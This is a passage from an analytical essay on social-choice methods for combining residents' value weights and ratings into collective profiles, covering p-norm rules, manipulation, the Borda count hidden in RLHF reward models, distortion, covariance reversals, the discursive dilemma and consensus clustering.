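With population weights, permissiveness comes first for p = 1 and p = 2, and religiosity comes first from p = 3. Large countries with low religiosity scores, such as Germany at 0.36 and Britain at 0.38, keep the median low. As p rises, more distant countries have more influence, and the most distant is Georgia, at 0.94. The final figure of 0.580 is the midpoint between Georgia and the Czech Republic, at 0.22. The other 32 countries could have any scores between those two without changing it.

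Both columns for religiosity end at the same number because the population weights stop mattering as p increases. The formula multiplies the distance for a country with a twentieth of the population by 0.05^(1/p), which is 0.22 for p = 2, 0.74 for p = 10 and 0.97 for p = 100. If an operator decided to count a household of five people five times as much as a person living alone, that decision would have no effect under the midpoint rule.

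The reversal in the parenthood column is stranger. For low p, parenthood by homosexual couples promotes permissiveness, but for p = infinity it slightly harms permissiveness. Software that used the p = infinity profile would treat permissiveness as a reason against such families because of a few countries at the far end of the scale.

The reversal in religiosity also depends on treating countries as the members of the group. Each country's figure is a share of its citizens, so the population-weighted mean of 0.495 is roughly the share of all people in the 34 countries who consider religion important. If each person were counted separately, as a 1 or a 0, the median would be 0, the mean 0.495 and the midpoint 0.5, so religiosity would never lead. Grouping people before combining their values can matter as much as the choice of p. An operator who summarises each street before combining the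 streets groups people in the same way.

### Residuals and the advice to decision-makers

To help decision-makers choose p, Lera-Leri and colleagues look at residuals, the distances between the individual entries and the collective one. For the Dutch rankings, the largest residual falls from 3 places with p = 1 to 2 places with p = infinity, while the average residual rises by at most 8 per cent. The drawback of p = infinity is that the collective ranking it produces is a five-way tie.

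For the Dutch matrices, the average residual rises much more. It reaches 0.5, while the largest residual falls from 1 to 0.5. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe the rise in the average as sevenfold, but their mean matrix implies that it is about 5.4-fold, since the matrix's entries average 0.093, which is also the average distance from a matrix of zeros. Using the mean lowers the largest residual only to 0.996, so it barely helps the most distant participants.

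The recommended first step is to plot how far the profile for each p is from the profiles for p = 1 and p = infinity. The point where the two distances are equal separates a "utilitarian" zone from an "egalitarian" one. It lies near p = 3 in the Dutch case and between 2 and 3 in the European one. Raising p beyond a second point, p = 13 for the Dutch rankings and p = 6 for the European preferences, hardly changes the profile. A decision-maker should check that the chosen p falls in the same zone for the matrices and for the value preferences, and then weigh the rise in the average residual against the fall in the largest residual.

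The residuals are useful because they show who loses out when the profile moves. The zones are less useful because they measure distances between profiles, not differences in what the profiles lead to. At p = 10, cost-effectiveness still leads the Dutch ranking by 0.15, three times the threshold for a tie, so it is probably still clearly first at p = 13, where the "fully egalitarian" zone begins. A community would learn more from a list of the values of p at which the system's choice changes. For the ten households, the choice changes only at about p = 3.5, so they would only have to agree on whether p should be above or below that.

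### Whether "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" are the right words

Lera-Leri and colleagues call the rule with p = 1 utilitarian, because it "maximises the total welfare", and the rule with p = infinity egalitarian, because it favours the worst-off member of society. The labels come from earlier work by the decision theorists Jacinto González-Pachón and Carlos Romero. The formula measures how close the profile is to people's values, not how well people fare under it, so the first rule does not always make people best off overall and the second does not always protect the vulnerable. A resident who reads the labels on a ballot could easily think that they do.

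*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses the more usual definition of utilitarian welfare, which is the average utility that people get from what the system chooses. In an example with ten other households, again using Anna's ratings, six give security a weight of 0.4 and four give it 0.9. The six score the small reserve at 0.66 and the large one at 0.60, so they hardly mind which they get. The four score them at 0.36 and 0.85. The median weight of 0.4 selects the small reserve, which has an average score of 0.54, compared with 0.70 for the large one. If scores measure welfare and are comparable between people, the "utilitarian" rule has chosen the option with lower average welfare.

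The mean weight is 0.6, which selects the large reserve. This is expected, because the mean profile reproduces people's average scores when they differ only in their weights. In that case, "utilitarian" describes p = 2 better than p = 1. The label would suit p = 1 if each person's loss of welfare were proportional to the unsquared distance between their values and the profile, at the same rate for everybody and every entry. There is no evidence for that assumption, and "majority rule" would be a more accurate name for p = 1 when the entries are zeros and ones.

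The egalitarian label has a different defect, which is that the midpoint rule identifies the worst-off as whoever gave the most unusual answer. In John Rawls's theory of justice, which Lera-Leri and colleagues invoke, the worst-off are the people with the least income, opportunity and other basic goods. Georgia pulls the European figure upwards because its value is far from the Czech Republic's, not because Georgians are poor. On a street with a shared battery, the rule could treat a household that puts its whole weight on backup to protect a wine cellar as worse off than a neighbour who uses a breathing machine but answered 0.5.

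Even if closeness is all that matters, the rule does not protect the person furthest from the profile overall, because it minimises the largest distance in any single entry. Summed over the 30 entries of the Dutch matrix, the "egalitarian" 0.5 profile is 15 away from every participant, while the matrix of zeros is 2.78 away on average. Only a participant who made more than 15 links would be closer to the 0.5 profile. Probably nobody did, in which case the 0.5 profile is further from every participant than the matrix of zeros is.

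### Exaggeration

The median has a strong practical advantage over the mean because people gain nothing from exaggerating. The mean for the first ten households is 0.34 when everyone answers honestly. One of the two that want 0.5 can raise it to 0.39 by answering 1.0. Like Ben's group, the seven that want 0.2 can get exactly that if they all answer 0 while the others stay honest.

If every household exaggerates, the seven answer 0, the other three answer 1.0, and the mean is 0.3. No household can then move the mean closer to what it wants by changing its answer. The mean now equals the share of households that want more than 0.3, so it no longer reflects how strongly households feel, which was supposed to distinguish it from a vote.

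Exaggerating in this way does not move the median. The households that want 0.5 are already above the median of 0.2, and answering 1.0 leaves them above it. They could move it only by answering below 0.2, which might lower it but could not raise it. The midpoint is much easier to manipulate than the median or the mean. A single household that changes its answer from 0.2 to 0 lowers the midpoint by 0.1 and the mean by only 0.02.

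The economist Hervé Moulin, in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peaked Preferences* (1980), worked out which rules have this protection when each person has one favourite point on a line and likes other points less the further they lie from it in either direction. Under mild conditions, these rules all take a median, though the operator may first add some fixed answers of its own. Adding five fixed answers of 1.0 to the ten real ones, for example, raises the median from 0.2 to 0.5. A street that wants to favour security can therefore add such answers openly and in advance, without giving anyone a reason to lie.

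The guarantee covers only one of the many numbers in a value system. Residents care about the reserve that all the numbers together produce, so a household may gain by misstating one entry to offset another. The median weights also may not add up to 1. If three households each give a weight of 0.6 to a different value and 0.2 to the other two, all three medians are 0.2, for a total of 0.6. Someone then has to rescale the medians, which can make a household's answer about cost affect the weight on security.

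Some researchers have applied the median to AI training, where the people who label data may misreport what they prefer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes one such method, the "Median-of-MLEs", which takes the median of statistical estimates of people's preferences. It protects only approximately against misreporting, partly because the estimates come from noisy comparisons.

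### The rule inside pooled training data

An operator could also skip the value survey, show residents pairs of battery schedules, and train software on their choices. Chatbot developers do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to score answers using people's comparisons of pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. They usually fit the reward model to the pooled comparisons without identifying who made each one. This fitting procedure contains an aggregation rule, though that may not be obvious.

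Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard procedure ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins in comparisons with the other options. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is a small gain for the majority and a large loss for the students who need the money.

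The same thing happens with the six households that put a weight of 0.4 on security and the four that put 0.9 on it. Sixty per cent of their pooled comparisons favour the small reserve. Because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not by how much, the software learns to rank the small reserve first, even though the large one has the higher average score.

With more than two options, the choice of what to compare also matters. Suppose the operator adds an 80 per cent reserve. Nobody expects a power cut that outlasts the 60 per cent reserve, so everyone rates the 60 and 80 per cent reserves equally for security, at 0.9, and gives the new option only 0.3 for cost. All ten households prefer the 60 per cent reserve to the 80. The six still rank the 20 per cent reserve first, and the four rank it last.

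| | Against 20% | Against 60% | Against 80% | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% reserve | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 60% reserve | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 80% reserve | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

The trained software now ranks the 60 per cent reserve first, though no household's preferences have changed and the 20 per cent reserve still beats both alternatives head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failing of the Borda count that RLHF inherits, and recommends building a chosen voting rule into the training objective. Here the change happens to favour the option with the higher average score. Adding an inferior version of the 20 per cent reserve to the menu would have strengthened the 20 per cent reserve instead, so whoever draws up the menu has some control over the result.

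Pooling is harmless in some circumstances. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned order matches the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average have the same distribution for every option and are independent between options. Disagreement about a battery is unlikely to meet the independence condition, because people who want a large reserve tend to dislike all the small ones.

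### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Fitting the comparisons better cannot recover information they leave out. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that identical comparison data can come from populations with very different welfare. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio called distortion, which is the average utility of the best possible policy divided by the average utility of the policy that a method learns. A distortion of 1 means that the learned policy matches the best possible average utility, and 2 means that it achieves half of it.

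Their model gives each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each option, and assumes that people choose the better of two options more reliably when the difference is larger. A parameter β sets how reliably. With β = 5, someone who gets 1 from one option and 0 from another picks the better one 99 per cent of the time. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

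(β ÷ 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5 this is about 2.5, even with unlimited participants. The proof uses a small minority with a great deal at stake, which is a realistic concern for the shared battery. Suppose one resident in ten relies on medical equipment and gets a utility of 1 from a very large reserve and 0 from every other option. The other nine get 0 from that reserve and 0.044 from every other option. With β = 5, every comparison then comes out at 50 per cent. The data look as if nobody cared either way, although the average utility is 0.1 for the very large reserve and 0.04 for each alternative.

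For the Borda count, Gölz and colleagues prove only that distortion is at most the square of that bound, which is about 6.4 when β = 5. Developers usually limit how far training may move a model from its starting point, and under such a limit the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning instead looks for a mix of outputs that no other permitted mix beats on average in pairwise comparisons. It achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion with or without the limit.

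These are worst cases, and a small experiment gives more typical figures. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. They compared the results for six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. Under a single policy trained with Nash learning, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28, compared with 1.12 when the four coffees were served at random. Training raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. A method that took account of people's groups reduced the worst-served group's distortion to 1.08.

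Distortion uses average utility as its standard, so it has the same problem of comparing one person's utility with another's. It also assumes that the people who supply the preference comparisons are the people the system serves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained system follows "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". An energy company would have this problem if it bought a model trained on households other than its customers'.

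An operator can check whether pooling has hidden a disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single one, and tested them on chatbot answers that some people had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version, differences between the options explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77 per cent for harmlessness, but only 53 per cent when the researchers combined the two sets. A fall like that suggests that a single score is combining several opinions. A battery operator can more easily record which household made each comparison. With enough comparisons from each household, the operator can estimate each one's weights separately and deliberately choose the rule for combining them.

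## Why a collective profile can choose what nobody wants

Even if an operator knows every household's weights and ratings, combining the weights in one step and the ratings in another can produce a choice that no household wants. Suppose two households share a battery and have to decide whether to charge it at midday or overnight. They judge both options on low bills and security of supply:

| | Weight | Midday | Overnight |
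|---|---|---|---|
| Household 1, low bills | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Household 1, security | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Household 2, low bills | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Household 2, security | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mean profile, low bills | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Mean profile, security | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Household 1 scores midday at 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54 and overnight at 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46. Household 2 gets the same scores, so both prefer midday. But under the mean profile, overnight scores higher than midday, by 0.7 to 0.3.

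Each household rates midday slightly better for the value it cares about and overnight much better for the value it hardly cares about. Averaging the weights raises the weight on the second value from 0.1 to 0.5, so ratings that barely mattered to each household decide the result.

### The missing covariance

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Take one value and one option. Let wᵢ be household i's weight on the value and xᵢ its rating of the option, and let w̄ and x̄ be the means across households. Write each number as the mean plus a deviation, so that wᵢ = w̄ + dᵢ and xᵢ = x̄ + eᵢ. Then:

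wᵢxᵢ = w̄x̄ + w̄eᵢ + x̄dᵢ + dᵢeᵢ

Now average this over all households. The two middle terms disappear, because deviations from a mean average zero. The average of dᵢeᵢ remains, and this is the covariance between the weights and the ratings. It is positive if households that care more than average about the value also tend to rate the option higher than average on it, and negative if they tend to rate it lower. Adding up over all the values gives:

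mean of the individual scores = score of the mean profile + sum of the covariances

For the two households, the covariances account for the whole reversal:

| | Score of the mean profile | Covariance, bills | Covariance, security | Mean of the individual scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midday | 0.30 | +0.12 | +0.12 | 0.54 |
| Overnight | 0.70 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.46 |

The problem vanishes if all residents have the same weights or all have the same matrix, since one set of deviations is then zero. It also vanishes if weights and ratings are uncorrelated. Even if they are correlated, the order of the options stays the same when the covariances for different values add up to the same total for every option, whether that total is zero or not. In all these cases the mean profile ranks the options by their average score, so it cannot overturn a unanimous choice.

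A covariance also does harm only if it outweighs people's actual preferences. Midday leads by 0.08 on average, while the covariance totals for the two options differ by 0.48. If midday had led by more than 0.48, the mean profile would have chosen it too.

There is some reason to expect a correlation in real data. In Súdwest-Fryslân, the researchers ranked each participant's values using that participant's own matrix, so a participant with more ones in the leadership row tends to rank leadership higher. The published averages do not show how large the resulting covariances are, but anyone with the individual matrices could calculate them in minutes.

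### Other rules have the same problem

Replacing the mean with another rule doesn't help. On a hypothetical second street, the two households have swapped matrices but kept their weights. Each puts 0.9 on one value, bills for one household and security for the other, and thinks overnight charging is far better for that value. Both therefore prefer overnight charging, by 0.94 to 0.06.

The two streets have the same two sets of weights and the same two matrices. A rule that combines the weights separately from the matrices, and treats households alike, must therefore produce the same collective profile for both. If that profile chooses midday, it overturns the second street's unanimous choice, and if it chooses overnight, it overturns the first street's. The median, the midpoint and every other distance-minimising rule have this problem. A rule can avoid it only if its result depends on which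 weights belong with which matrix.

When households share a matrix, using their mean weights can't select an option that they all like less than another, but some other rules can. Suppose three households all put 0.7 on low bills, and each puts the remaining 0.3 on a different value (quiet, landscape or backup power). They agree that option A rates 0.5 for bills and 0.9 for each of the other values, and that option B rates 0.8 for bills and 0 for the rest. All three prefer A, by 0.62 to 0.56. The median weights are 0.7 for bills and 0 for everything else. Once the operator rescales them to add up to 1, bills get the entire weight and B wins by 0.8 to 0.5.

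### Combining beliefs and values

Decision theorists found a similar difficulty long before anyone built value matrices. In Bayesian decision theory, a person assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a utility to each outcome, then chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, asked whether a group could decide in the same way. They set four conditions:

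- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- If all members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
- The group never chooses an option if another would be better in everyone's eyes.

They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs meets all four conditions, so the group has to adopt one member's probabilities whatever the others think.

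The battery example fits this framework if the ratings are probabilities. A household's rating of midday charging for security could be the probability that it gets through the winter without losing power. The household's score then multiplies a probability by the importance of the outcome. The operator averages probabilities and importance separately, which the theorem shows can go wrong.

But the ratings can reflect things other than probabilities, such as a household's own tariff or what it means by "security", and differences of this kind aren't disagreements about facts. The theorem also concerns rules that have to work for every combination of beliefs and values people might hold. It shows that a conflict can arise, but not how often. An operator with thirty households only needs a rule that works for those thirty, and can test whether it does.

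Later theorists avoided the result by weakening its requirements. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler required the group to respect unanimity only where people agree on the relevant probabilities, and showed that the group's beliefs and values must then both be weighted averages of the members'. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also required the group to revise its beliefs correctly as evidence comes in. With only a minimal unanimity condition, he found that the group must average values in the ordinary way but combine beliefs geometrically, by multiplying probabilities instead of adding them. This doesn't help the two households, because with geometric means in the matrix, midday would score 0 and overnight 0.63.

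### The discursive dilemma

A group's decisions can also contradict each other when its members only answer yes or no. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a company owned by its employees, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They have agreed to give it up only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

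| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three employees reject the sacrifice, yet each reason for it has majority support. If the group votes on the reasons and draws the conclusion from them (a premise-driven procedure), it makes a sacrifice that every member opposes. If it votes directly on the conclusion, it rejects a sacrifice that the majority opinions on the reasons support. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges.

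List and Pettit's theorem applies to more than majority voting. It assumes at least two people and a set of connected propositions, such as P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". A rule for forming collective judgments should accept any rational combination of individual judgments and treat all people alike and all propositions alike. List and Pettit proved that no rule that meets these conditions always produces collective judgments that are complete, consistent and include everything that logically follows from them.

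Groups can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. They can let one person decide, or vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. Majority voting also avoids the problem if an odd number of people can line up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is at one end. The three employees cannot line up this way because each is the lone dissenter on one question and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

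Averaging weights and matrices resembles the premise-driven procedure, since the operator combines the reasons and the software derives the conclusion from them. However, the employees all accept the same rule for getting from reasons to a decision, whereas the two households have different weights. A mean profile is also always consistent, because its choice follows from its own numbers. List and Pettit's theorem therefore doesn't apply to it directly. In both cases, though, the procedure overturns a unanimous verdict.

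Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, made that the central issue. One of his examples has almost the same numbers as the battery. Two partners consider an investment that pays back ten times their stake if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if the chance of success exceeds 10 per cent. The first partner gives the events probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and the second gives them 10 and 90. Both put the chance of success at 9 per cent and would decline. Averaging their estimates gives each event a probability of 50 per cent, which raises the chance of success to 25 per cent and leads to a decision to invest. The gap of 16 percentage points is again a covariance. The partners want the same thing, so disagreement about the facts is enough to cause the reversal.

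Nehring also showed that such cases are hard to avoid by changing the voting rule. When a decision requires all three of its criteria to be met, a group can avoid overturning a unanimous verdict by accepting a criterion only if more than two thirds of its members do. But when a decision requires at least two of four criteria, every rule that settles the criteria separately can overturn a unanimous verdict, unless the rule always follows one member's judgments.

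A battery scheme could adopt a rule of that sort. Suppose it raises the reserve whenever at least two of four warning signs are present. Three residents all expect a storm, which is one of the signs, and each also sees a different second sign. All three would raise the reserve. But the storm is the only sign that a majority accepts, so the scheme leaves the reserve where it is.

### Whether a unanimous choice should stand

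Nehring thinks that a group may sometimes overrule a unanimous verdict. The partners in his example are investing their own money, so overruling them would be paternalistic, and one can argue that people are entitled to make mistakes in their own affairs. He then changes the example so that they are trustees of a child's fund. Their preferences no longer count for their own sake, and each trustee matters only as a source of information. If the two events are independent, it shouldn't matter which trustee is optimistic about which event, so the group may be right to rely on the 25 per cent estimate and invest.

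By this standard, households that pay for a battery and live with its results should get midday charging if they all want it. A panel of engineers that sets a hospital's reserve is more like the trustees.

I think the source of the disagreement matters just as much. If the two households are rating the same facts, at least one is wrong about bills and at least one is wrong about security. Suppose household 2 is right about bills and household 1 is right about security. Overnight charging rates 1 on both values and midday rates 0, so overnight is better for both households and the mean profile gives the right choice. If household 1 is right about bills and household 2 is right about security, midday is better on both values, by 0.6 to 0.4. A tariff sheet and a record of past power cuts would show which household is right better than any aggregation rule could. Nehring assumes that people have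 already shared what they know, so an operator should first make sure that they have.

If the ratings differ because the households' circumstances differ, both can be right, and their shared preference for midday should stand.

### Splitting a value into several

In that case the operator can replace each disputed value with more precise ones, as Abia Alonso (2025) recommends in his master's thesis. He criticises Lera-Leri and colleagues for combining matrices and weights independently. In his example, some people think carrying a gun serves security and others think it threatens security. Averaging their ratings produces a meaning of "security" that neither side would recognise, so the average weight on it cannot guide a decision. He would instead define two values, private security and collective security, whose meanings everyone agrees on, and let people differ only in their weights.

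This works for the battery. Suppose household 2 has a cheap night tariff and household 1 does not, and that household 1 worries about power cuts in the early morning and household 2 about cuts in the evening. Two values become four, and everyone can now accept the same ratings:

| | Midday | Overnight | Household 1's weight | Household 2's weight | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills without a night tariff | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
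| Bills with a night tariff | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Backup in the early morning | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Backup in the evening | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The mean weights now give midday 0.54 and overnight 0.46, which are the households' own scores, but the list of values is longer. If thirty households each needed their own version of both values, the profile would have 60 rows and would be little more than a list of everyone's answers.

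Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, would combine personal ratings only where people differ slightly in how they understand a value. Where people hold opposite views, the averaged ratings may not match anyone's view. A longer version of the paper, *Finding our common moral values* (2025), suggests leaving a value out of the collective profile if people's ratings for it are too far apart. That test is simple, but the spread of ratings alone does not determine whether averaging can reverse a choice. Widely spread ratings cannot do so if everyone gives the value the same weight. In the two-household case, the test might also exclude both values and leave the profile empty.

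### Keeping decisions close to individual decisions

The same three researchers also propose a more general remedy, which they call minimal decision divergence. An operator looks for a collective profile that leads to decisions as close as possible to those each person's own value system would lead to, rather than one that resembles people's profiles. Their main example is participatory budgeting, in which citizens decide how to spend public money. Each citizen's value system would lead to a certain list of funded projects, and the collective one should lead to a list as close as possible to all of these. Abia Alonso and colleagues define the principle and leave the method to future work. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) applies it by limiting how far a group's profile may lie from each member's.

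The longer version allows "as similar as possible" to be measured by pairwise choices, complete rankings or numerical scores, and these can lead to different decisions. Take the ten households from the previous section, of which six slightly prefer the small reserve and four strongly prefer the large one. If we count pairwise choices, the small reserve wins because choosing it goes against only four households. If we use the squared distance between scores, the closest collective scores are the households' average scores, so the large reserve wins.

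All these versions preserve a unanimous choice between two options. If everyone scores midday higher than overnight, midday also has the higher mean, median and midpoint score.

### Value-oriented and action-oriented aggregation

Abia Alonso's thesis, completed a few months before the paper, had already turned the idea into a formula and compared it with the usual approach. Both of his methods look for collective weights that add up to 1 and are never negative, and both assume that everyone shares one matrix. Value-oriented aggregation applies the distance-minimising rules from the previous section to people's weights. Action-oriented aggregation instead chooses the weights whose scores J for the available actions are closest to people's own scores, by minimising the sum of:

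|Jₖ(a) − J(a)|ᵖ over all people k and actions a

Abia Alonso's version also scores the decision not to take an action. He proves that the average weights solve both problems when p = 2, and that the two methods also give the same result if there are only two values or two people.

His smallest example of a difference has three people, three values and one action, commuting by private car. Each person cares about a single value. Individual freedom favours driving, with a rating of 1, while environmentalism and transport efficiency both oppose it, with −1. The value-oriented method gives each value a third of the weight for every p, so driving scores −0.33. The action-oriented results depend on p:

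| p | Freedom | Environmentalism | Transport efficiency | Score for driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| infinity | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

With p = 1, the collective score has to match the median verdict of −1, which is possible only if freedom has zero weight.

He also compared the methods on random weights and matrices, with between one and ten actions. With three people and three values, the two methods ranked the values in the same order in 80 per cent of cases for p = 1 and 90 per cent for p = infinity. With five people and five values, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. Real communities are not random, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the choice of method would matter. They also measure agreement on the order of values, not on the actions chosen.

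His test on the European Values Study shows why that distinction is important. It extends Lera-Leri and colleagues' European case to 36 countries and adds liberalism and conservatism to religiosity and permissiveness. He presents the test only as a proof of concept, since the survey was not designed for this. The largest differences appear for p = infinity. The last two rows below multiply his weights by his matrix:

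| | Value-oriented | Action-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on religiosity | 0.285 | 0.257 |
| Weight on permissiveness | 0.215 | 0.090 |
| Weight on liberalism | 0.237 | 0.341 |
| Weight on conservatism | 0.263 | 0.312 |
| Score for divorce | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Score for parenthood by homosexual couples | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The action-oriented method cuts the weight on permissiveness by more than half, but both scores barely change. Many different sets of four weights produce nearly the same two scores, and nothing in the method favors a set that resembles anyone's values. No country could have the weights it found, because Abia Alonso constructed the data so that religiosity and permissiveness together always have exactly half the total weight, and here they have 0.35.

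The car example has the same defect. He argues that each method has a unique solution when p is above 1, but for the action-oriented method this is true only if there are enough different actions. With p = 2, freedom must get a third of the weight, but any split of the rest between environmentalism and transport efficiency gives the same score for driving, so the equal split in the table is one of infinitely many solutions.

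### What the operator gives up

The two households show how little the operator can infer from verdicts about the reasons behind them. Adjusting only the weights doesn't improve the fit, because the mean matrix rates midday 0.3 and overnight 0.7 on both values, so the operator has to change the matrix as well. Abia Alonso notes that his approach also works when people have different matrices, and the closest collective scores are then 0.54 for midday and 0.46 for overnight. Each household's own profile produces exactly these scores. So does a profile that rates midday at 0.54 and overnight at 0.46 on both values, whatever its weights. All three profiles fit the verdicts perfectly but imply different reasons for them.

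A resident who asks why the battery charges at midday could therefore get an answer that the operator worked out backwards from the decision. Nehring calls this "post-hoc rationalization" and illustrates it with seven judges, who must find both a duty of care and negligence before they award damages. He applies a rule that respects unanimity by choosing the set of collective judgments whose least-supported judgment has the most support. When two judges change their minds about the duty of care, the panel's finding on negligence switches from yes to no, although no judge has changed their mind about negligence.

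When two neighbours own a battery together, invented reasons may matter little as long as both get what they want, but they matter more for a municipality. List and Pettit point out that public bodies, trusts and committees often have to justify their decisions by principles they have already announced, and a decision without reasons gives people nothing to hold them to later.

An honest explanation is still possible if the operator averages each value's contribution to the score, which is the weight multiplied by the rating, instead of averaging weights and ratings separately:

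| | Midday | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution of low bills | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Average contribution of security | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Average score | 0.54 | 0.46 |

This table keeps the unanimous choice and shows how much of each score comes from each value. The operator can still update it from running totals when a household joins. But it doesn't separate how much people care about low bills from how much they expect to save, so it can't score an option that residents haven't rated.

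Collective weights are most useful for judging new options. If the supplier introduces a new tariff, an engineer can estimate how well each charging plan would serve each value, then use the mean weights to choose a plan. Action-oriented weights are risky here because the method fitted them only to the old actions. In the European example, a new policy that fully served permissiveness and nothing else would score 0.215 with the value-oriented weights and 0.090 with the action-oriented ones, even though the two sets give nearly the same results for divorce and parenthood.

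Abia Alonso similarly recommends the value-oriented method when the actions are not known in advance, as when a charity collects its donors' priorities. He recommends the action-oriented method for a fixed list of actions, as in participatory budgeting or disaster response. *Finding our common moral values* adds that the calculation grows with the number of actions, and suggests using a sample of them if there are many.

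A shared battery involves both familiar and unforeseen decisions. Residents can rate a handful of reserve levels and charging times, and the operator can average their scores. For anything unforeseen, the software can use the mean weights until residents can rate the new options. If the two methods give different results for a familiar option, the operator can use the covariances to identify which value is responsible and ask residents what they meant by it.

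## Giving different groups different profiles

If residents still disagree after explaining what they meant by a value, an operator can sort them into groups and compute a profile for each. One method starts from value systems that people have stated or researchers have estimated, and another infers the groups from people's choices.

### Linking people who are close enough

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, by Arturo Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, describes the first method. Each person contributes a matrix, a set of value weights and two tolerances, which say how far a group's matrix and weights may lie from their own. The groups then form in four steps:

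1. The software links two people if their matrices are closer together than either person's tolerance for matrices, and their weights are closer than either person's tolerance for weights.
2. Each person's numbers move a little towards those of everyone they have a link with, and a little back towards that person's original numbers.
3. The software checks the links again using the new numbers. It cuts links between people who are now too far apart and adds links between people who have come close enough.
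4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with an ever weaker pull back, until people with links between them have the same numbers. Everyone who can reach each other through a chain of links forms a group, and the numbers they share are its profile.

For one entry x in person i's matrix, the second step is:

xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + ε · Σ (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)) + α(t) · 2(xᵢ(0) − xᵢ(t)) ÷ (1 − ωᵢ)²

The sum runs over the people j who have a link with i. The constant ε sets how fast linked people approach each other, and α(t) shrinks towards zero over time. Person i's original weight on the value is ωᵢ, so people resist change more on values that matter to them.

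Although the pull back fades, it determines which entry the group comes to share. That entry is a weighted mean of the members' original entries, with each person's entry counting in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − ωᵢ)². Anna gives security a weight of 0.6 and Ben gives it 0.2, so her rating of how well a reserve serves security counts four times as much as his.

When applied to value weights, the same idea can move a group's profile away from a weight its members agree on. Anna and Ben both give the environment 0.2. If wide tolerances put them in one group, the profile that maximises their combined utility gives the environment only 0.07, and cost and security 0.47 each. Lowering the weight on security would sharply reduce Anna's utility, and lowering the weight on cost would sharply reduce Ben's. Since the weights must add up to 1, most of the reduction falls on the environment, where a lower weight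 reduces their utility less.

A group's profile can also lie outside a member's tolerance, although Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' definition of the problem forbids this. Suppose four residents have the same value weights but rate the small reserve at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for security, and each has a tolerance of 0.25. Each resident is close enough to the next to be linked, so all four form one group, whose profile has an entry of 0.5. The first and last residents are then 0.3 away from the profile. This happens because the software compares residents' current numbers with each other but never compares the result with their original ratings. An operator could add that comparison at the end and let anyone outside their tolerance leave the group.

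The method is "decentralised" because each household's device could exchange numbers with a few others, with no central server holding everyone's answers. This is meant to protect privacy, but in the experiments every participant could compare numbers with every other, which removes much of that protection.

### The Dutch participants in one group or 45

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân consultation, using the matrices and rankings that Siebert and colleagues had estimated. They set the tolerances from the distances between all pairs of participants. A quarter of the pairs were closer together than the narrowest tolerance, and the widest tolerance equaled the largest distance between any pair.

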